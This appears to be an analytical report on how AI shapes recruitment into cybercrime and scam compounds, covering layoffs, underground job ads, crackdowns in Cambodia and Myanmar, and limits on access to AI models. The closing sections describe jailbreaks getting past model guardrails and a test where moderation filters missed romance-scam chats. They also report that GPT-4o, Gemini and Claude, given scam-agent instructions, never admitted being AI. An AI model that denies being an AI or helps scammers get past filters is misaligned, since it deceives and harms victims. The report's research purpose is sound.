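Police are the best source on offenders' income. If investigators recorded the training, previous jobs, AI tools and criminal earnings of every suspect, including those who did not use AI, researchers could compare people arrested in 2022 with those arrested in 2026. Seoul police have collected most of this information for one man. A few hundred such files would show whether newcomers make up a larger share of offenders and whether they earn enough to stay in cybercrime or fraud.

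## Job losses, young people and recruitment into online crime

AI may also push people into online crime by making legal work harder to find. Hughes and colleagues suggest that this could be the most important way generative AI disrupts cybercrime. They imagine mass layoffs, an economic downturn and a weak job market pushing skilled developers into get-rich-quick schemes, fraud and hacking. They do not test this possibility. If they are right, employment policy may matter more than policing.

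The conjecture is about w, the legal pay in the entry condition. For someone looking for work, w is the pay of a job times the chance of getting one. For a graduate who would earn $3,000 a month and has a 90% chance of finding a job, w is $2,700. If the chance drops to 60%, w drops to $1,800, even though salaries haven't changed. F, the cost of punishment, also falls, by Becker's reasoning about prison.

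The paper's own evidence comes from forum conversations. Users began to worry more about losing coding work in mid-2025. Late that year, a freelance web developer complained that clients had become impossible to find and that people were using AI to produce a few projects, then advertising themselves as professionals with years of experience. Another user replied that there was still room for good developers. Both were already on an underground forum, so their exchange does not show that lost work brought anyone there.

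AI can also lower pay for criminal work. Since January 2026, forum users have reported falling prices for software services and less freelance work, and some supplement their fraud income with low-paid manual jobs. A programmer whose legal work has lost value to AI may also earn less for code sold to criminals. The conjecture that AI job losses push people into online crime therefore depends on legal prospects falling further than criminal ones.

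### Job advertisements on underground forums

The closest thing to hiring statistics for this trade is a study by the Russian security company Kaspersky. *Dark web attracts laid-off workers, teenagers, and elite talent* (2025) summarizes the study, which covers 2,225 vacancies and résumés posted on underground forums between January 2023 and June 2025. The number of posts roughly doubled between the first quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2024, and was still at that level in the first quarter of 2025. The median job seeker was 24, and some were teenagers. About 69% of job seekers named no preferred field, which Kaspersky takes to mean they would accept any paid work.

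| Role | Task | Share of vacancies | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineer | Takes software apart to see how it works | Not in the top five | Over $5,000 a month |
| Penetration tester | Looks for ways into networks | 12% | $4,000 a month |
| Developer | Writes attack tools | 17% | $2,000 a month |
| Money launderer | Hides the origin of stolen money | 11% | About 20% of the team's income |
| Carder | Steals payment data and turns it into money | 6% | About 30% |
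| Traffer | Steers victims to phishing sites or infected downloads | 5% | About 50% |

Kaspersky calls these figures salary expectations, so they may mix what employers offered with what applicants hoped for, and nobody checked what anyone received. Actual pay in the compounds often differed greatly from what was promised. Someone promised a 50% share also earns nothing if the team steals nothing.

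Even at face value, the developer's $2,000 is less than a full-time minimum-wage job paid in Britain in 2025. A programmer laid off in London would earn more working in a supermarket, without risking prison. The conjecture is more plausible in poor countries, where $2,000 could be several times what a programmer earns. It is also more plausible for people who can do reverse engineering, a scarcer skill.

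In its announcement, Kaspersky attributes the surplus of résumés over vacancies (55% to 45%) to "global layoffs" and an influx of younger candidates. The announcement gives no data on why people were looking for work, and it doesn't mention AI. The link to AI appears in the headline of Khaleej Times' *AI layoffs drive technology workers to dark web jobs*. Kaspersky sells monitoring of these forums and recommends it in the same announcement, so the company gains if businesses worry about former employees.

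The announcement gives the 55% figure for 2025, but Kaspersky's *What does the dark web job market look like in 2025* gives it for the whole period since 2023. If the latter is right, the figure does not show a recent change. The sample is also small, at around 220 posts a quarter, so adding or losing one busy forum could greatly affect the trend. The median age covers only the job seekers who mentioned their age.

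An earlier Kaspersky study found a much lower share of résumés. Of the 867 advertisements it examined, 229 (26%) were résumés and the rest were vacancies (Reed, 2023). The two samples probably differ too much to compare, because the earlier study selected posts by keyword and developers accounted for 61% of its advertisements. The increase from 26% to 55% therefore may not mean that criminal employers went from searching for workers to choosing among them. The earlier study also found that posting peaked in March 2020, as the pandemic began, so this market can surge without AI.

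Data on pay over time would help to explain the doubling. If layoffs had pushed people into the market, résumés should have grown faster than vacancies, and offered pay should have fallen. If criminal groups were expanding, vacancies and pay should both have risen. Kaspersky reports that résumés began to rise at the end of 2023, which fits the layoff explanation a little better, but it gives only one pay figure for each role and no trend.

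### What AI has done to young people's jobs

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analyzed American payroll records through June 2026 in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed jobs. The gap was 15% in July 2025. Since November 2022, employment in this age group had fallen by about 11% in these jobs and risen by about 10% in less exposed ones, which together produce the 19% gap (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81).

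The gap seems to come mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, with little sign of extra layoffs or lower base pay. Experienced workers have no comparable gap. Hughes and colleagues worried about skilled developers losing their jobs, but the people affected in these data are mostly beginners who were never hired. Still, a computing graduate who cannot find a first job probably knows more than most newcomers to a hacking forum, so a weaker form of the conjecture could still be true.

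It is uncertain how much of the gap AI caused. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap remained when they excluded technology firms and computer occupations, and when they accounted for higher interest rates. But it shrank when they accounted for education, and it is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. Part of the trend also began before generative AI became widespread.

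French and Canadian researchers found weaker evidence of job losses from AI. In *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France post, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. However, contract terminations have also fallen, and firms that use AI intensively have about the same total employment as others. A November 2026 Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI caused the fall in youth hiring in Canada, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Earlier that year, Mehdi and Frenette, also of Statistics Canada, wrote that recent trends might equally reflect the aftermath of the pandemic, rapid population changes or trade tensions with the United States.

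SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a survey of 1,250 American workers in which about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, while about 9% credited AI with a promotion or other advancement. The survey question leaves out people who were never hired, who are the main concern in the payroll data. Still, 3% of an American labor force of roughly 170 million is about five million people. If one in 10,000 of them turned to cybercrime, that would be 500 new offenders, which is a lot for a skilled trade but far too few to show up in national crime figures.

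All of this evidence comes from rich countries, and none of it covers Russia, Ukraine or Nigeria. Far more serious cybercriminals live in those countries than in France or Canada, and an offer of $2,000 a month is more attractive there.

### The order of events

Underground job posts had doubled by early 2024 and then stayed level for a year. Forum users began worrying about AI and their jobs only in mid-2025, and the gap for young American workers was still widening in June 2026. If AI-related job losses had driven the posts, their number should have kept rising during 2024 and early 2025. Kaspersky's data end in June 2025, before the gap was widest.

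Hiring had weakened somewhat before the doubling. A brief from the Stanford economics institute SIEPR cites studies that found weaker hiring of young, AI-exposed workers in the United States and Britain beginning in 2022. ChatGPT came out on November 30 of that year, so it can hardly explain a decline that had begun earlier. Rising interest rates and cuts at technology companies that had overhired during the pandemic are more likely causes. Job losses may therefore have sent people to underground forums in 2023 without AI having much to do with it.

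### Does losing a job lead to cybercrime?

Losing a job raises ordinary crime. In *Job Displacement and Crime*, Rege, Skardhamar and colleagues followed young Norwegian men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs. The rate at which police charged them with crimes rose by 20% in the year of the layoff, and the effect then declined. The effect was especially large for property crime, as one would expect if people were replacing lost income, but violent and drug-related crime rose too, partly because the men had more free time. A programmer mostly needs free time to learn a new kind of hacking, so a layoff can make cybercrime easier to enter as well as reducing legal earnings.

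*Job Loss, Credit, and Crime in Colombia*, by Khanna, Medina and colleagues, found that mass layoffs in Medellín raised arrests of the workers who lost their jobs and of other young people in their families. The increase was smaller for workers in booming sectors, where legal jobs were easier to find. This is good evidence that legal job opportunities affect crime, though it concerns crime in general rather than online crime.

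The best study of cybercrime itself found no clear effect of having a job. *Cyber-Offending and Traditional Offending over the Life-Course* (Weulen Kranenbarg, Ruiter and colleagues, 2018) combined Dutch police and population records from 2000 to 2012, covering all 870 adults suspected of a crime that requires a computer, mostly breaking into systems, and 1.1 million people suspected of other crimes. It tested whether each person was more likely to be a suspect in years with a job than in years without one, which removes fixed differences between people, such as talent or upbringing. In the table, asterisks mark statistically significant results.

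| Situation | Change in odds of being a cybercrime suspect | Change in odds for other crime |
|---|---|---|
| Job outside IT, compared with no job | −10% | −7%* |
| Job in IT, compared with no job | +14% | −11%* |
| Studying IT, compared with not studying | +6% | −12%* |
| Studying another subject, compared with not studying | +10% | −8%* |
| Living with a partner, compared with living alone | −31%* | −21%* |
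| Living with a partner and child, compared with living alone | −46%* | −19%* |

Taken at face value, the second row contradicts the conjecture, because people committed slightly more cybercrime while they worked in IT. Weulen Kranenbarg and colleagues suggest that IT jobs create more opportunities for cybercrime by giving people knowledge and access to systems. But with only 870 suspects, the estimate is very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% lower odds to about 84% higher, so the study cannot rule out that IT jobs reduce cybercrime as much as they reduce other crime.

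The study also provides little evidence about online fraud, which it groups with the other crimes. Jobs did reduce offending for that group, so losing work may push people toward fraud more than toward hacking, especially since fraud takes less skill.

Other work on unemployment and cybercrime is weaker. *Estimating Causes of Cyber Crime* (Al-Suwaidi, Nobanee and Jabeen, 2018) tries to relate unemployment and economic growth to cybercrime across countries, but it uses counts of attacks, which are a poor guide to where attackers live. *A mathematical model of cybercrime contagion* (Madubueze, Tijani and colleagues) assumes that unemployment drives youth cybercrime, so it can show the consequences of that assumption but cannot test it.

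There is also some evidence that people with insecure online incomes are reluctant to get deeply involved in crime. *Entanglement* (2022) examined people active on both an internet marketing forum and cybercrime forums. They seemed to limit their involvement on the most openly criminal forums, much as informal workers in traditional markets prefer to avoid criminal ties. Someone who loses a programming job may likewise turn to search spam or dubious marketing, where the law is less clear, without moving on to openly criminal work.

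### Teenagers

Most teenagers are too young for the jobs in these studies, and they often turn to online crime for reasons other than losing a job. Scattered Spider is a loose group of English-speaking hackers who phone companies' help desks and pose as employees locked out of their accounts. It became famous for its 2023 attack on the casino company MGM Resorts. In November 2024, American prosecutors charged five alleged members, aged 20 to 25. In July 2025, British police arrested four people aged 17 to 20 over attacks on Marks & Spencer and other retailers. Security researchers had linked those attacks to the group.

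A 2017 report by Britain's National Crime Agency drew on interviews with offenders to describe how young people get into hacking. Many had started on video game cheat websites and moved from there to criminal forums. They wanted to solve a challenge and impress their friends, and money was not necessarily a priority. Hughes and colleagues similarly found that newcomers value companionship as much as knowledge.

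For a 16-year-old, w in the entry condition is the pay from a few hours of part-time work, and juvenile courts usually keep F low. Much of the gain is what Becker called psychic income. A weak job market for graduates therefore has little direct effect on most teenagers' incentives. It may affect older teenagers, who have less of a career to lose if employers have stopped hiring beginners. The Colombian results suggest that job losses can also affect teenagers indirectly, when a parent or older sibling loses a job.

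Scattered Spider's kind of attack does not obviously require AI. A native English speaker with enough nerve can already talk to a help desk. These teenagers therefore differ from the Nigerian or Cambodian workers for whom translation opened new markets.

The median age of job seekers in Kaspersky's data is 24, which falls within the age group that has the 19% gap in American employment. This suggests a possible link between job losses and online crime, but people in their early twenties are overrepresented in many kinds of crime, and Kaspersky's job seekers may not be American.

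### What a test would need

Comparing unemployed people with employed people can't show whether job loss causes crime, because whatever made someone lose a job, such as drinking or dishonesty, may also lead to crime. *The relationship between job displacement and crime* (Bennett and Ouazad) avoids this problem by studying long-serving Danish workers who lost their jobs in sudden mass layoffs, which have little to do with any one person's conduct. To separate the effect of AI from the effect of losing a job, researchers would also have to compare layoffs in occupations exposed to AI with layoffs elsewhere at the same time, and with layoffs from before 2022.

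Police records of hacking contain too few suspects to show whether layoffs lead to more of it. The Dutch study found 870 suspects over 12 years in a country with about 13 million adults, which is between five and six per million adults a year. At that rate, police would identify about one suspect every two years among 100,000 laid-off workers. An increase of 20%, as in Norway, would add one suspect every nine years. Even if programmers were ten times as likely as other adults to be suspects, the same increase would add only about one a year.

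Online fraud produces many more suspects, so researchers could link fraud records to layoffs in the same way. They would need a different comparison for young people who were never hired. For example, they could check whether the gap in fraud charges between graduates in exposed and less exposed subjects was wider for the class of 2025 than for the class of 2019.

Job posts are a more promising source of evidence on hacking, if someone collects them differently. Kaspersky could extend its data through 2026 and publish monthly figures on résumés, vacancies and pay for each role, along with each applicant's language, age and last legal job where the post mentions them. If Hughes and colleagues are right, résumés from former programmers should increase in the months after legal hiring falls, and by more than résumés from people in less exposed trades. Criminal employers should also offer programmers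 less pay over the same months.

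## Police action and where the workers go next

Police can shrink the supply of labor for online crime by raising q, the chance of punishment in the entry condition, or F, the severity of that punishment. Several governments have tried to do this since 2025. They have emptied some large compounds and arrested two alleged kingpins, but much of the work has moved to smaller or more remote sites.

### Why the risk is low

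Koorimannil, the Indian captive who posed as "Ella", worked in Myanmar and wrote to people in at least 17 countries. Kinetz found that a US-registered company carried one in five signals from devices at four compounds there. If a dairy farmer in Georgia loses $2,000 to such a worker, the local police have no authority in Myanmar, and the money has probably already left the country as cryptocurrency. Few police forces would seek help from several foreign governments over that sum. *Protecting Americans from China-Linked Scam Centers* (2026), by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, reports that local US police often file such cases as isolated frauds, so the cases never reach federal investigators who could connect them.

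Some operators also have protection. Loughlin (2025) writes that Cambodian compounds stood on property owned by politically connected businessmen, and that the authorities quietly dropped any investigations they opened. American prosecutors allege that the Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate, bribed officials in two Chinese security ministries for protection and advance notice of raids.

### The claim that police catch fewer than 0.05%

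Gressel and colleagues write that fewer than 0.05% of perpetrators are ever caught. They cite the Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *International Scammers Steal Over $1 Trillion in 12 Months* (2024), but the text of that post doesn't contain the figure. It seems to come from *To Catch a Hacker*, a study by Eoyang, Peters and colleagues for the American think tank Third Way. The World Economic Forum repeated it in 2020 as a low estimate for the United States, according to Dark Reading's *The Cybercrime Pandemic Keeps Spreading*. Gressel and colleagues apply the figure to scammers in general.

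Eoyang and colleagues estimated that American police made about 900 arrests for computer crime in 2016. They divided this by the 298,728 complaints that the FBI's internet crime center received that year to get an arrest rate of 0.3%. Since only about one victim in six reports the crime, they divided that rate by six and got 0.05%.

The result is the number of arrests per crime, which is very different from the share of criminals whom police catch. Someone who defrauds 100 people a year, with an independent 0.05% risk of arrest for each crime, would have about a 5% chance of being arrested within the year. The arrests were also mostly for hacking, while the complaints included online fraud, and the count excluded arrests by foreign police.

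The claim that only 0.05% of perpetrators are prosecuted is almost certainly wrong for scam workers. China prosecuted about 78,000 people for online fraud in 2024. If that were 0.05% of the total, there would be 156 million perpetrators, more than the population of Russia. Cambodia alone put 5,032 suspects in pre-trial detention between July 2025 and October 2026, according to Xinhua's *972 sites raided, 23,760 foreigners deported in Cambodia's anti-scam operations* (2026). That is 1.7% of the industry's estimated 300,000 workers, though some of those detained may be trafficking victims or may never be convicted.

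The older study was right that most victims don't report scams. In a 2026 survey of 58,900 adults in 42 markets, the Global Anti-Scam Alliance found that 9% had lost money to a scam in the past year and 3% had reported one to the authorities, so at most a third of those who lost money reported it. But a single rate doesn't show how the risk of arrest differs by rank. Chat workers work in the rooms that police raid, while The Star's *Cambodia wants to shed its scam image* (2026) describes hardly any arrests in Cambodia of the powerful people whom the United States has linked to scams.

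### The crackdowns of 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 a multinational operation targeted compounds around Myawaddy, on Myanmar's border with Thailand. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, ordered a national crackdown on 16 July. Weeks later, researchers still saw several compounds operating openly, as they describe in Interaksyon's *Cambodia is vowing to ‘rid’ the country of scam compounds* (2025).

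Pressure on owners increased that October, when the United States and Britain imposed sanctions on the Prince Group. American prosecutors charged its chairman, Chen Zhi, and moved to seize about $15 billion in Bitcoin. Another crackdown followed on the Myanmar side of the Thai border. During a border conflict with Cambodia, Thailand bombed several casino and hotel complexes that it called scam centers, according to CSIS's *From Fraud to the Frontlines*.

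On 6 January 2026 Cambodia deported Chen, who had advised two Cambodian prime ministers, to China rather than to the United States, which had publicly charged him. A visible crackdown and an exodus of workers came just afterward, according to the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. Many workers presumably left because even a man with Chen's connections had lost his protection, though the raids alone might have driven them out. In March lawmakers approved sentences of up to life in prison for running scam operations, and in August the government announced the "complete eradication" of large-scale operations.

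Cambodia's own figures are hard to reconcile. The August column below comes from ABC News' *Cambodia claims it has wiped out online scam compounds* (2026) and the October column from Xinhua. Both counts start in July 2025.

| Cambodia's running total | To 20 August 2026 | To October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sites raided | 624 | 972 |
| Foreigners deported or repatriated | 58,266 | 23,760 |
| Suspects in pre-trial detention | 3,477 | 5,032 |

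The reported running total of deportations fell by more than half, which is impossible unless officials counted different things. The number of raided sites rose by 348 in about ten weeks, mostly after the announcement of eradication. Those sites may have been small, since the government claimed only to have ended large-scale scamming. Outsiders can't check their size because the government has not published a full list of raided sites, according to CNA's *Cambodia to target scam 'masterminds' as critics question crackdown's effectiveness* (2026).

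Officials have also said that more than 210,000 suspected foreign scammers left voluntarily, the German broadcaster DW reports. That would be 70% of the industry's estimated total workforce of 300,000, from one country. Either many of them were not scam workers, or the industry was much larger than estimated.

In June 2026, Amnesty International reported that Cambodia had 86 compounds as of April, up from 53 a year earlier. It found signs of state intervention at only 24 of them, while officials claimed action against more than 250 centers. AsiaOne's *Amnesty says Cambodia scam centres still operating despite crackdowns* (2026) quotes Amnesty as calling many of the interventions "reactive, ineffective". Amnesty and the officials probably count different kinds of places, and the rise from 53 to 86 may partly reflect a more thorough search. Still, 62 known compounds with no sign of intervention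 are hard to reconcile with a campaign that was supposed to finish in April.

Bosses may have known about some raids in advance. NYSEAN's *Raids across Phnom Penh and Surrounding Areas Disperse Scam Workers* summarizes reports that residents saw many workers leave before the police came. In the Miami Herald's *Cambodia scam centers persist despite crackdown, report says*, Julia Dickson of the Washington think tank CSIS calls most of the crackdown "quite performative" and suspects that someone warns the key people. By August the police had detained nearly 30,000 people at 624 sites, or about 48 per site. One division in Myanmar had 300 staff, so the police were either raiding small offices or arriving after most people had left.

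The crackdown has also had real effects. *Cambodia cracked down on scams costing Americans billions* (Mahtani, 2026) describes whole floors of luxury towers above the Mekong deserted after police raids. Michael Brosowski, who founded the anti-trafficking charity Blue Dragon, told AP in August that calls from trafficked people had decreased drastically but not stopped. His evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on government figures, but his charity is Vietnamese and may hear little from Africans or South Asians.

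### The American Strike Force and the UN convention

The United States set up an interagency Scam Center Strike Force in November 2025. One of its targets is Xinbi Guarantee, a Chinese-run online marketplace for scammers. In September 2026 the strike force acted against Xinbi and restrained $52 million in cryptocurrency in one day, according to the Justice Department's *Scam Center Strike Force Conducts Seizures of Chinese-Run Illicit Scammer Marketplace* (2026). In October it charged scammers based in Africa and tied to China, according to Alaska Native News' *Scam Center Strike Force Expands Reach to Target Global Crime Syndicates* (2026).

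The Strike Force is part of a wider American campaign. On 24 November the Justice Department (2026) announced more than 400 cases against over 800 defendants since an executive order in March. *US seizes nearly $17 billion in global war on scam rings* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the defendants include people who made fake jury-duty calls from prison in Georgia as well as scammers in foreign compounds, so the total is not a count of arrested compound staff. The nearly $17 billion seized may be mostly the Prince Group's Bitcoin, if the department included it.

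The campaign dismantled 29 compounds and rescued more than 2,200 trafficked workers, according to *DOJ Charges More Than 800 in Massive Scam Crackdown, Recovers Billions* (Chastain, 2026), a post on a conservative American blog. The rescued workers are about 0.7% of the estimated workforce. Seizures hurt owners, and the $17 billion seized is a lot even compared with the $88 billion to $114 billion that the UN's drugs and crime office estimates such scams took in during 2025. But seizures do little to free captive workers unless the owner closes the compound as a result.

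The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, is meant to help police get electronic evidence from other countries. It opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025 and takes effect only after 40 countries ratify it. Crackdowns so far have relied on national police and deals between governments. Faster evidence sharing would help with the Georgian farmer's case, but it would not make a government investigate a businessman it protects.

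### Why scammers prefer foreign victims

China's policing affects whom scammers target. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and is generally critical of Beijing, argues that China pursues scams on Chinese victims and mostly ignores scams on foreigners. In March 2021 the Ministry of Public Security released a video of men arrested for fraud in Myanmar chanting that "Chinese don't scam Chinese". Later that year China's highest court issued an opinion on overseas fraud that covered victims inside China and appeared to leave out foreign victims. Chinese scam groups in Southeast Asia began targeting foreigners instead almost immediately.

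A small difference in the risk of punishment can be enough to make operators switch from Chinese to foreign victims. Suppose punishment would cost an operator $100,000, and the chance of it is 5% with Chinese victims and 1% with foreigners. The operator then prefers foreigners even if they bring in up to $4,000 less. AI translation lowers the cost of switching, but it didn't cause the switch originally, which began before ChatGPT came out.

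The court clarified in July 2024 that defrauding foreigners is also a crime, and the commission counts at least 40 cases in recent years against people in China who targeted them. But in December 2025 the ministry's list of 100 wanted fraud suspects still covered only scams on Chinese citizens. The imbalance may be partly practical, because foreign victims almost never report to Chinese police, which leaves prosecutors without evidence. Other governments also put their own citizens first. For example, the stated purpose of the American campaign is to protect Americans.

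### Where the work has moved

In Myanmar, operators have moved away from the border. Kinetz reports that satellite images show at least 25 new compounds deep inside the country since the crackdown in autumn 2025. Devices at 13 or more of them connected to Starlink satellite internet between early March and the end of May 2026. The device data strengthen the evidence for those sites, since satellite images alone cannot show what people do in a building. Neither the images nor the device data show how many people work at the new compounds or whether they came from the border compounds.

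Dickson describes workers in Cambodia flooding the streets during the raids with nowhere to go and no way home, and then entering another compound, "some willingly, often not willingly". Amnesty International found that the authorities treated many of them as immigration offenders. This raises F for trafficking victims and makes them less likely to ask the police for help.

Operators also recruit Cambodians. *‘I Was Forced to Shock Them’* (2026) describes a 27-year-old security guard whom recruiters lured to a compound on Bokor Mountain in January 2026, at the height of the crackdown. His captors forced him to punish Chinese workers. Cambodians have no visas to overstay and attract less attention than foreigners, so they are an obvious replacement if deportations make foreign workers scarce. One man's case is not enough to tell how often this happens.

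China took back more than 8,000 of its citizens from Southeast Asian scam centers in 2025. Ordinary participants typically get sentences of a few months to a few years. They come out with little money, a criminal record and few skills besides scamming, so their legal pay is lower than before they left, and some still have reasons to scam. The commission describes some of them opening small operations in flats and offices that target only foreigners. In one case, four men working from an apartment in Jiangxi province wrote to Japanese men.

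As scam jobs have moved to other countries, they have gone more to local recruits than to workers from abroad. In January 2025, Nigerian police raided a center in Abuja where four Chinese nationals had allegedly recruited and trained 101 Nigerians to target people in Britain. In Palau, a small Pacific country, however, hundreds of foreigners entered through China and Southeast Asia to work in scam centers. Since early 2024, police have also found centers in Angola, Namibia and Zambia linked to Chinese nationals, so the industry was spreading before the largest crackdowns began.

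In October 2026, an international operation against West African scams led to 28 arrests and freed 117 trafficking victims (Starks, 2026, *West African scammers targeted in joint international government-industry operation*). Participants called it the first joint operation to focus on the region. It also removed more than 3.7 million fraudulent accounts, which probably disrupted scammers' work more than the arrests.

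### Flats or software

Raids make captive workers more expensive. In the earlier estimate, a captive bought for $5,000 and held for a year costs about $1,017 a month. If a raid or a hurried move ends the arrangement after four months, the monthly cost rises to $1,850, while the price of software stays the same. Gressel and colleagues expect this to push operators toward automation.

But raids can also make workers cheaper for a while. An operator who picks up a stranded worker in Phnom Penh pays no $5,000 to a trafficker and no airfare. Without the purchase price, the same estimate falls to $600 a month. Operators who can find these workers have less reason to invest in software, at least until the supply runs out.

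They can also operate without a compound. Four friends in a flat need no guards and attract less attention than a building with barred windows. Of the two responses, scattering has much better evidence. The evidence includes the Chinese court cases, the low number of people per raided site in Cambodia, and what Stephanie Baroud, the INTERPOL analyst, told Bloomberg. She said Cambodian compounds were splintering into smaller operations, some in residential areas.

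The claim that raids speed up automation rests mostly on inference. The U.S.-China commission writes that syndicates are responding to crackdowns above all by adopting AI and other technology faster. But much of its evidence on AI, including a 2024 advertisement for face-swapping software, predates the main crackdowns, when scammers were already adopting these tools for other reasons. The commission also accepts that AI has not reduced trafficking into the compounds, and says that syndicates use AI to find vulnerable recruits on social media.

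A group of four in a flat cannot hire speakers of many languages, as a large compound can. Chinese official media describe scammers working from flats as using translation software to court foreign men. AI may therefore first help people leave the compounds and keep scamming, and only later replace them.

AP used device records for the compounds from the charity International Justice Mission and payment analysis from the company TRM Labs. The same data could help test whether raids encourage automation. Researchers could divide the money reaching a group's wallets by the number of devices at its sites, then compare groups that police raided with similar groups they did not raid. If raids speed up automation, money per device should rise faster in the raided groups. If raids only scatter people, the same number of devices should reappear at more addresses, with about the same money per device.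 Operations in ordinary flats would be the hardest to include, because their traffic looks like any other household's.

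## Whether limits on access to AI models change who enters

Model access controls are the rules and checks on who may use a model and for what. They let an AI company refuse a scammer's or hacker's request, or close the account, without knowing where the person is, whereas police have to find people before arresting them. These controls probably keep some beginners from breaking into computers, because the strongest help comes from a few closely watched models. They do little to keep people out of online fraud that needs only translation and friendly chat.

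### Country limits and identity checks

Country limits depend on where a user is, and sometimes on who owns the user's company. In September 2025 Anthropic barred Chinese-run companies, according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). Anthropic had already excluded companies based in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. OpenAI says in *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* that it will block anyone who uses a payment method from a country it does not support.

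Limits on access by country hardly affect the scam compounds, because AI companies support most of the countries that host them. Cambodia is on OpenAI's list of supported countries for developers, and a ChatGPT plan costing about $5 went on sale in Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar in October 2025, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT Go plan to 16 new Asian countries* (2025). In April 2026, the list in Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude.ai?* included Laos and Nigeria but not Myanmar.

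Thirty of the 34 insiders who discussed AI with Gressel and colleagues reached ChatGPT through a VPN. Location checks are evidently easy to get past, but these workers may have used VPNs for another reason. Even if ChatGPT was already available where they worked, a VPN would have hidden the compound's location, which managers who feared surveillance by China may have wanted.

North Korea is a clearer test. Anthropic excludes the country but still had to ban many accounts that North Korean IT workers were using. The exclusion did not stop this government-run program, and nobody knows how many less determined people it kept out.

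Identity checks are harder to get past than country limits. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a check for certain uses, in which a person must show a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Photocopies, digital IDs and temporary paper IDs are not accepted. The check raises the cost of tools and learning (c in the entry condition). It also raises the risk of punishment (q), because a user who asks for help with ransomware has already given the company a real name.

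An identity check is a smaller obstacle for an organized group, since scam compounds already buy identities and make captives scan their faces for bank accounts. A teenager working alone is more likely to give up or use his own passport.

### Guardrails against hacking requests

Guardrails screen the request itself. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic's most capable models block requests for things like ransomware or mass data theft as they arrive. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* describes how this works on Claude Fable, the strongest model Anthropic offers to the general public. One program monitors the model's internal activity for signs of misuse, and a second determines how to handle anything the first flags. Anthropic calls these safeguards "extremely difficult" to break, though not impossible.

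Forum users have noticed guardrails getting stronger. Hughes and colleagues found that jailbreaks were easy to find at first, but that after late 2024 users struggled to find any that worked for more than a week. In 2026 jailbreaking methods became more elaborate. Hughes and colleagues conclude that guardrails add enough cost and trouble to hold back low-skilled users, but cannot deter motivated attackers. They suggest tracking what forum sellers charge for services that guardrails are supposed to prevent, such as fake nude images, because those prices should stay high if guardrails work.

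This is good evidence that guardrails annoy beginners, but it doesn't show how many gave up for that reason. They often could not tell which part of an AI-written program had failed, so many would have got stuck anyway. Users who found a lasting jailbreak also had a reason to keep quiet, because AI companies can block a method once it becomes public.

### The filter test on romance scams

Friendly chat is much harder to block. Gressel and colleagues tested three filters that AI companies offer to developers: Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective API. Ethics rules kept them from sending real victims' conversations to outside companies, so they had GPT-4.1 write 250 romance-baiting conversations based on a scammer's playbook. Each covered seven days, with 30 to 50 messages a day, and stopped before anyone asked for money. Three experts on these scams checked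 40% of the conversations for realism.

If a filter flagged even one message, the researchers counted the whole conversation as flagged. They did the same with invented tax scams, overpayment scams (a buyer pretends to have paid too much and demands the difference back) and ordinary chats.

| Conversations (250 of each) | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI Moderation | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
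| Overpayment scam | 75.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Romance baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The paper's headline result is that the filters detected 0.0% of the 250 romance-baiting conversations. OpenAI's filter flagged 47 of them, but Gressel and colleagues read the flagged messages and found that every flag was a mistake. For example, the filter had classed an affectionate remark about someone's awkwardness as harassment.

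A filter that flags conversations for the wrong reason can still help a company find suspicious accounts, though. OpenAI's filter flagged 47 romance-baiting conversations and only one ordinary one. It may simply react to flirting, which the ordinary chats may have contained little of. The researchers would have needed to test it on honest flirtation to tell whether it was detecting scams or just flirting.

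Even if the difference is real, most of the flagged people would be innocent. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is a romance scam. Among a million conversations, the filter would flag 188 of the 1,000 scams and about 4,000 of the 999,000 honest conversations, so fewer than 5% of the flagged conversations would be scams. A company would need further checks before closing accounts.

The researchers recommend judging whole conversations instead of single messages, such as by looking for intimacy that grows quickly and then turns to money. But if the person who takes over to ask for money works without AI, the AI company sees only the friendly part of the conversation. A better sign might be one account that carries on a hundred affectionate conversations under several names.

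Gressel and colleagues also gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 the instructions they had written for their scam agent, then asked each model 100 times, in five different wordings, whether it was an AI. None ever disclosed that it was. Newer Claude and ChatGPT models sometimes do, but only if the victim thinks to ask.

### Bans and resale

Companies can also ban accounts for past misuse. These bans depend partly on outside help, such as the tip from WhatsApp that preceded OpenAI's action against the network in Poipet. Bans make access harder but do not always end it, because some banned users return with stolen credentials or resold access.

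OpenAI and Anthropic both limit resale of access, most strictly for their hacking tools. OpenAI forbids customers with special security access from reselling it or passing it on to outsiders. Anthropic requires separate approval for each service or product that uses such access for customers, and it does not yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own prompts.

The rules for ordinary access are much looser, because much of the AI business is other companies building products on these models. This let sellers of software for scam compounds offer translation and suggested replies. To tell scammers from honest businesses, a model company would have to examine such a seller's customers closely.

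### Special access for vetted users

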